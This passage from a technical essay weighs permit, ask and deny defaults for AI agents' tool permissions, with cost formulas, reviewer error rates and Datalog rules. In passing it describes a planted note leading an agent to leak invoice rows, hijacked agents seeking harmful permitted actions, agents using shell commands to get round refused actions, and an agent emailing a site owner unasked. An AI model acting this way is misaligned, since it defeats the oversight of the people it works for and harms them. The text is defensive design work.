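Suppose H is 100, B is 1 and A is 0.2. Let a be 40% and r be 6%, roughly the rates among Yan's participants who judged every action.

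| Chance that the action should be denied (q) | Permit | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.10** | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | **0.66** | 0.99 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 2.26 | **0.95** |

Permitting is cheapest when q is below about 0.43%, asking is cheapest between about 0.43% and 1.8%, and denying is cheapest above that. The three costs behind these thresholds are invented, and an office would have to estimate its own.

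The range in which asking is best depends heavily on how often people make mistakes. In *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011) study a program that can likewise allow a request, deny it or refer it to a central server, which they assume never makes a mistake. With an error-free reviewer and the costs above, asking would be best for any q from 0.2% to 80%.

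Real reviewers are much less reliable. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of them harmful, using one of four approval screens. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but summarised the combined effect of the steps in a single statement.

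The last two columns of the table show the result of applying the cost formula to their error rates. One column keeps A at 0.2, and the other raises A in proportion to the median decision time, which ranged from 16.3 seconds for the simplest screen to 38.6 seconds for the full log.

| Screen | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | Asking is cheapest (A fixed) | Asking is cheapest (A rises with time) |
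|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 0.63% to 1.28% | 0.63% to 1.28% |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 0.53% to 1.58% | 0.68% to 1.39% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 0.48% to 2.02% | 0.89% to 1.20% |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 0.45% to 2.63% | 0.72% to 1.80% |

The full log reduces errors, but if we count reading time, asking is worthwhile over a narrower range than with the short description. The summary of the combined effect has the best results in both columns, although its advantage over the full log in wrongful approvals could be due to chance.

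Asking is never the cheapest option unless:

> A < (1 − a − r) × BH / (B + H)

With the original costs and a 6% rate of wrongful refusals, asking people is not worthwhile if they approve more than about 74% of harmful requests. Real reviewers may come closer to that figure than these volunteers did. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and under the formula, asking is worthwhile only when they are rare, at about 1 request in 100.

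### Too few cases to estimate q

Suppose the manager has reviewed 100 uncovered requests and would have allowed them all. If every value of q was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate of q is now 1/102, or 0.98%, which favours asking. Molloy and colleagues also describe a pessimistic method, which calculates expected damage from the average over the worst 5% of possibilities. This method uses 3.9% for q, which favours denying.

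Permitting an action by default would require about 230 reviewed requests with no refusals under the average estimate, or about 920 under the pessimistic one, and a new tool has no such record.

### Attackers and persistent agents choose their actions

Even a long record may be misleading, because q depends on who chooses the requests. Molloy and colleagues tested their method on a company's real policy, which covered 852 users and 881 permissions. The policy allowed only 0.9% of the possible combinations, so a request chosen at random should almost always be denied. Since people don't choose at random and the researchers had no usage logs, they varied the share of valid requests, using mostly valid requests to represent normal use and mostly invalid ones to represent an attack. Although the policy stayed the same, q ranged from low to high.

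An attacker who controls an agent will look for harmful actions that the engine permits. If a share s of uncovered requests comes from hijacked agents and all of these should be denied, then:

> q = (1 − s) × q in ordinary use + s

Suppose q is 0.2% in ordinary use, low enough to make permitting the best default. If 1 uncovered request in 400 comes from a hijacked agent, q rises to 0.45% and asking becomes better than permitting. At 1 in 50, q is 2.2% and denying is the best default. The attacker will also prefer the most damaging actions, so H will be higher than an estimate based on the log.

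An agent can cause similar problems without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Agents often try something new because the usual method has failed, so a high proportion of the actions a policy doesn't cover are likely to be workarounds.

### How denials change behaviour

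A denial can prompt the agent to try something new. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits on their network access, files and privileges. When the environment blocked an action, some agents retried it, some tried a different approach and some gave up.

When the engine refuses an action, trying another route can be the right response. The researchers found a permitted solution for 82 of the tasks, and for 32 of these it differed from the benchmark's own solution. But if the policy broadly allows shell commands, the agent may use one to do what the engine has just refused.

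Retries matter most when a person makes the decision. In one part of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payments by AI agents, 4,960 test runs produced 9,385 payment calls, and the policy denied every one. A person might be less consistent. Someone who wrongly approves a harmful request 40% of the time, judging each attempt independently, has a 64% chance of approving it at least once in two attempts and a 78% chance in three. The engine should store each refusal and apply it to repeats of the same request.

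Explaining the refusal also helps. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken, the agents repeated blocked calls less often and corrected 48 actions, up from 34.

Denials also affect users, who may write a broad exception or turn off the checks if they meet too many. The evidence for this is indirect. The firewalls Wool studied often had overly broad rules, and many of the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected involved agents running without a person's approval, but neither source shows that earlier denials were the cause.

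In the cost formula, this reaction raises B. If 1 false denial in 200 led to an exception that eventually cost 100, B would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the break-even point from 0.99% to 1.48%. Administrators can limit the effect by making it easy to add an exception for only the request that was denied.

### Reversible, confined and cumulative harm

H is smaller if someone can undo the action. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), coding agents ran without an approver but with YoloFS, a file system that lets them reverse their changes. The agents reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs without a reversal, 33 ended in harm. Overall, about 35% of the dangerous runs ended in harm. If the same were true in the office and reversals took no time or effort, H would fall from 100 to about 35 and the break-even point would rise to 2.8%.

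Withdrawing a permission cannot undo some actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that it does not recall information that has already reached someone.

A *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, can also reduce H. If an agent works on a disposable copy of the office's files and has no network access, its worst mistake may be only as bad as a blocked task. H then equals B, and permitting is the better of the two fixed defaults when q is below 50%.

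The formula evaluates each action separately, so it misses harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A note planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, an approved recipient. If the rules cover only the tool and the recipient, they permit the call and the default never applies.

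Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It can allow a request, identify a violation or return "unknown" if its records are incomplete. In tests with two small models, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 attack runs each. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When records were incomplete, however, blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for harmless work to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

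### Three arguments about the default

The main argument for default deny is the principle of fail-safe defaults, and the cost formula adds another. An office often knows little about q for a new action, but the loss from denying it is at most B, while the loss from permitting it can reach H. This favours denial as long as B is small. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015) gives the counterexample of fire exits, which should open by default in a fire. An agent that can shut down a leaking server may be in a similar position. If the loss is 100 from blocking a needed shutdown and 1 from allowing a needless one, denying is better only when q exceeds 99%. An attacker who can trigger the emergency state can also exploit a permissive default, so the office needs a reliable way to detect real emergencies.

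Default permit makes sense inside a sandbox, where writing a rule for every harmless command would take a lot of work and prevent little harm. But the sandbox itself must have strict limits. The strict environment used by Davidovich and colleagues allowed network traffic only to listed destinations, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Within those limits, agents could run any command the system supported, so the setup in effect applied default deny at the edge of the environment and default permit inside it.

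Those limits also made all 12 agents complete fewer tasks. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the limits prohibited.

A third argument is that fixed rules inevitably block legitimate work that nobody foresaw. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, allowing a payment tool exposes a user who wants only an inbox summary to theft, but forbidding it blocks another user's refund. Ma and colleagues raise a similar objection to policies that need a rule for each possible purpose. Both groups respond by making the rules more flexible. Sapien writes a policy for each task, and MetaPermit evaluates new tools by general attributes. This leaves fewer actions uncovered, but both systems still deny any action their rules don't allow.

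Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for a plan that its existing permissions cover. For example, an agent preparing a report might analyse approved records on the office's own computers, or send a larger dataset to an outside service. If both methods are good enough, the agent should choose the first, which needs no new permission. If no permitted plan is adequate, it can ask for a specific extension of its permissions. The user then answers one question about the plan instead of several about individual calls. Tasks are still held up when they have no permitted solution or the agent fails to find one.

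### Different defaults for different classes of action

A single default for every action would apply the same rule to a recoverable deletion and a public announcement. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* describes a way for administrators to set defaults for particular users, resources or types of resource, as well as for the whole system. For agents, the type of operation is a natural starting point for setting defaults because it affects both how much harm an error can do and how well the office knows what it wants to permit.

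A *completeness statement* records that second kind of knowledge. It asserts that the policy contains every permission for a certain class of actions, so the engine can safely treat any other action in that class as forbidden. The idea is the same as the "windows of expertise" in locally closed databases. In Datalog, the office could write:

```
complete(edit).   complete(share).
deny(A, F)  :- forbidden(A, F).
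deny(A, F)  :- request(A, F), complete(A), not permitted(A, F).
refer(A, F) :- request(A, F), not complete(A),
               not permitted(A, F), not forbidden(A, F).
```

The third line applies the closed world assumption to editing and sharing. The last rule refers uncovered requests for any other operation, and the office decides separately whether to ask about them or deny them and review the denials later. If someone forgets a completeness statement, the engine refers uncovered requests instead of permitting them.

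| Operation | Is the list of permissions complete? | Treatment of an uncovered request |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, share | yes | deny without asking |
| Read | no | ask |
| Delete | no | move the files to a recoverable area, and ask before erasing them |
| Publish | no | deny, and review the request later |

The two kinds of denial need different labels in the log, because a denied edit means the manager has ruled the action out, while a denied publication means only that nobody has decided whether to allow it.

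Completeness statements suit narrow tools whose permitted uses someone can list, such as a payment tool with six approved suppliers. They are much harder to justify for a shell or a web browser, whose legitimate uses keep changing. Each statement should also specify the version of the tool it covers, because a list that was complete for the old version may not be complete for the new one. Zhou and Zhang recommend reassessing a permission when a tool's behaviour changes.

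### Deciding about publishing

When the office adds the publish operation, the manager has made no decisions about it, so a completeness statement would be false. Publication is also hard to reverse, which makes H large. If the agent were equally likely to ask about each of the five folders, q would be 80%, because the manager would allow publishing only from the reports folder. If 95 out of 100 requests were for reports, q would fall to 5%, but denying would still be the best default under the illustrative costs.

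People may be more careful about publishing than about other actions. When Yan's participants judged every action, 7 of 34 approved an unrequested public post about the user's trip, well below their average for overreaching actions. With that approval rate and the other numbers unchanged, asking would be the best default up to a q of about 3.4%. That is still below 5%, so the office should start by denying publication. The manager can review the refused requests at the end of the day, so no agent has to wait for an answer, but legitimate reports may be delayed by up to a day.

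### Changing the policy after denials

Suppose the log contains 20 different denied requests to publish after two weeks, not counting retries.

| Folder | Denied requests | Manager's decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports | 14 | allow | permit publication of reports that someone has cleared |
| drafts | 3 | refuse | tell the agent that drafts are not for publication |
| budget | 1, after the agent read an outside email | refuse | check for a hijacked agent |
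| personnel | 2 | refuse | forbid every operation on the folder, and find out why the agent tried |
| archive | 0 | refuse, when asked | none |

The manager approves reports after looking at what the agent wanted to publish. The 14 requests in the log are not a reason to approve, since an attacker or a faulty agent could generate as many. The manager has now decided about all five folders, so the office can add the statement complete(publish), which lets the engine deny other publishing requests without referring them.

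The reason for each denial helps determine what needs to change. In other parts of *APort Vault*, the policy denied 187 payment calls. Of these, 148 had a recipient who wasn't on the approved list, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 broke a limit and 9 lacked an audit code. An administrator might add a legitimate recipient to the list or raise a limit, but an invalid amount or a missing code is usually a mistake for the agent to correct.

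Anyone adding a prohibition should first test it against the permissions already in force. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026), one author and three language models turned the written descriptions of five public test policies into prohibitions. Even when the text contained an explicit restriction, such as "only" a certain group may do something, 50% to 70% of the resulting prohibitions blocked something the policy allowed. Without a check, the prohibitions would have withheld 16% to 78% of everything the policies granted. In 97% of the conflicts found, a different rule granted the request.

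The same could happen in the office if its handbook said that only the communications officer may publish news. Prohibiting everyone else from publishing would override the agent's new permission to publish reports. Before activating a prohibition, the administrator should search for requests that the current policy permits but the prohibition would block, and have the manager decide each case.

New permit rules also change q for the requests that remain uncovered. Of the 20 denied requests to publish, 6 should have been denied, so q was 30%. Once the rule for reports covers the other 14, q for the rest is 100%. In a less extreme case, if 1 uncovered request in 100 is harmful and a new rule covers 90 of the harmless ones, 1 of the remaining 10 is harmful. A long period without incidents may therefore justify more permit rules, but the default for everything else may need to become stricter.
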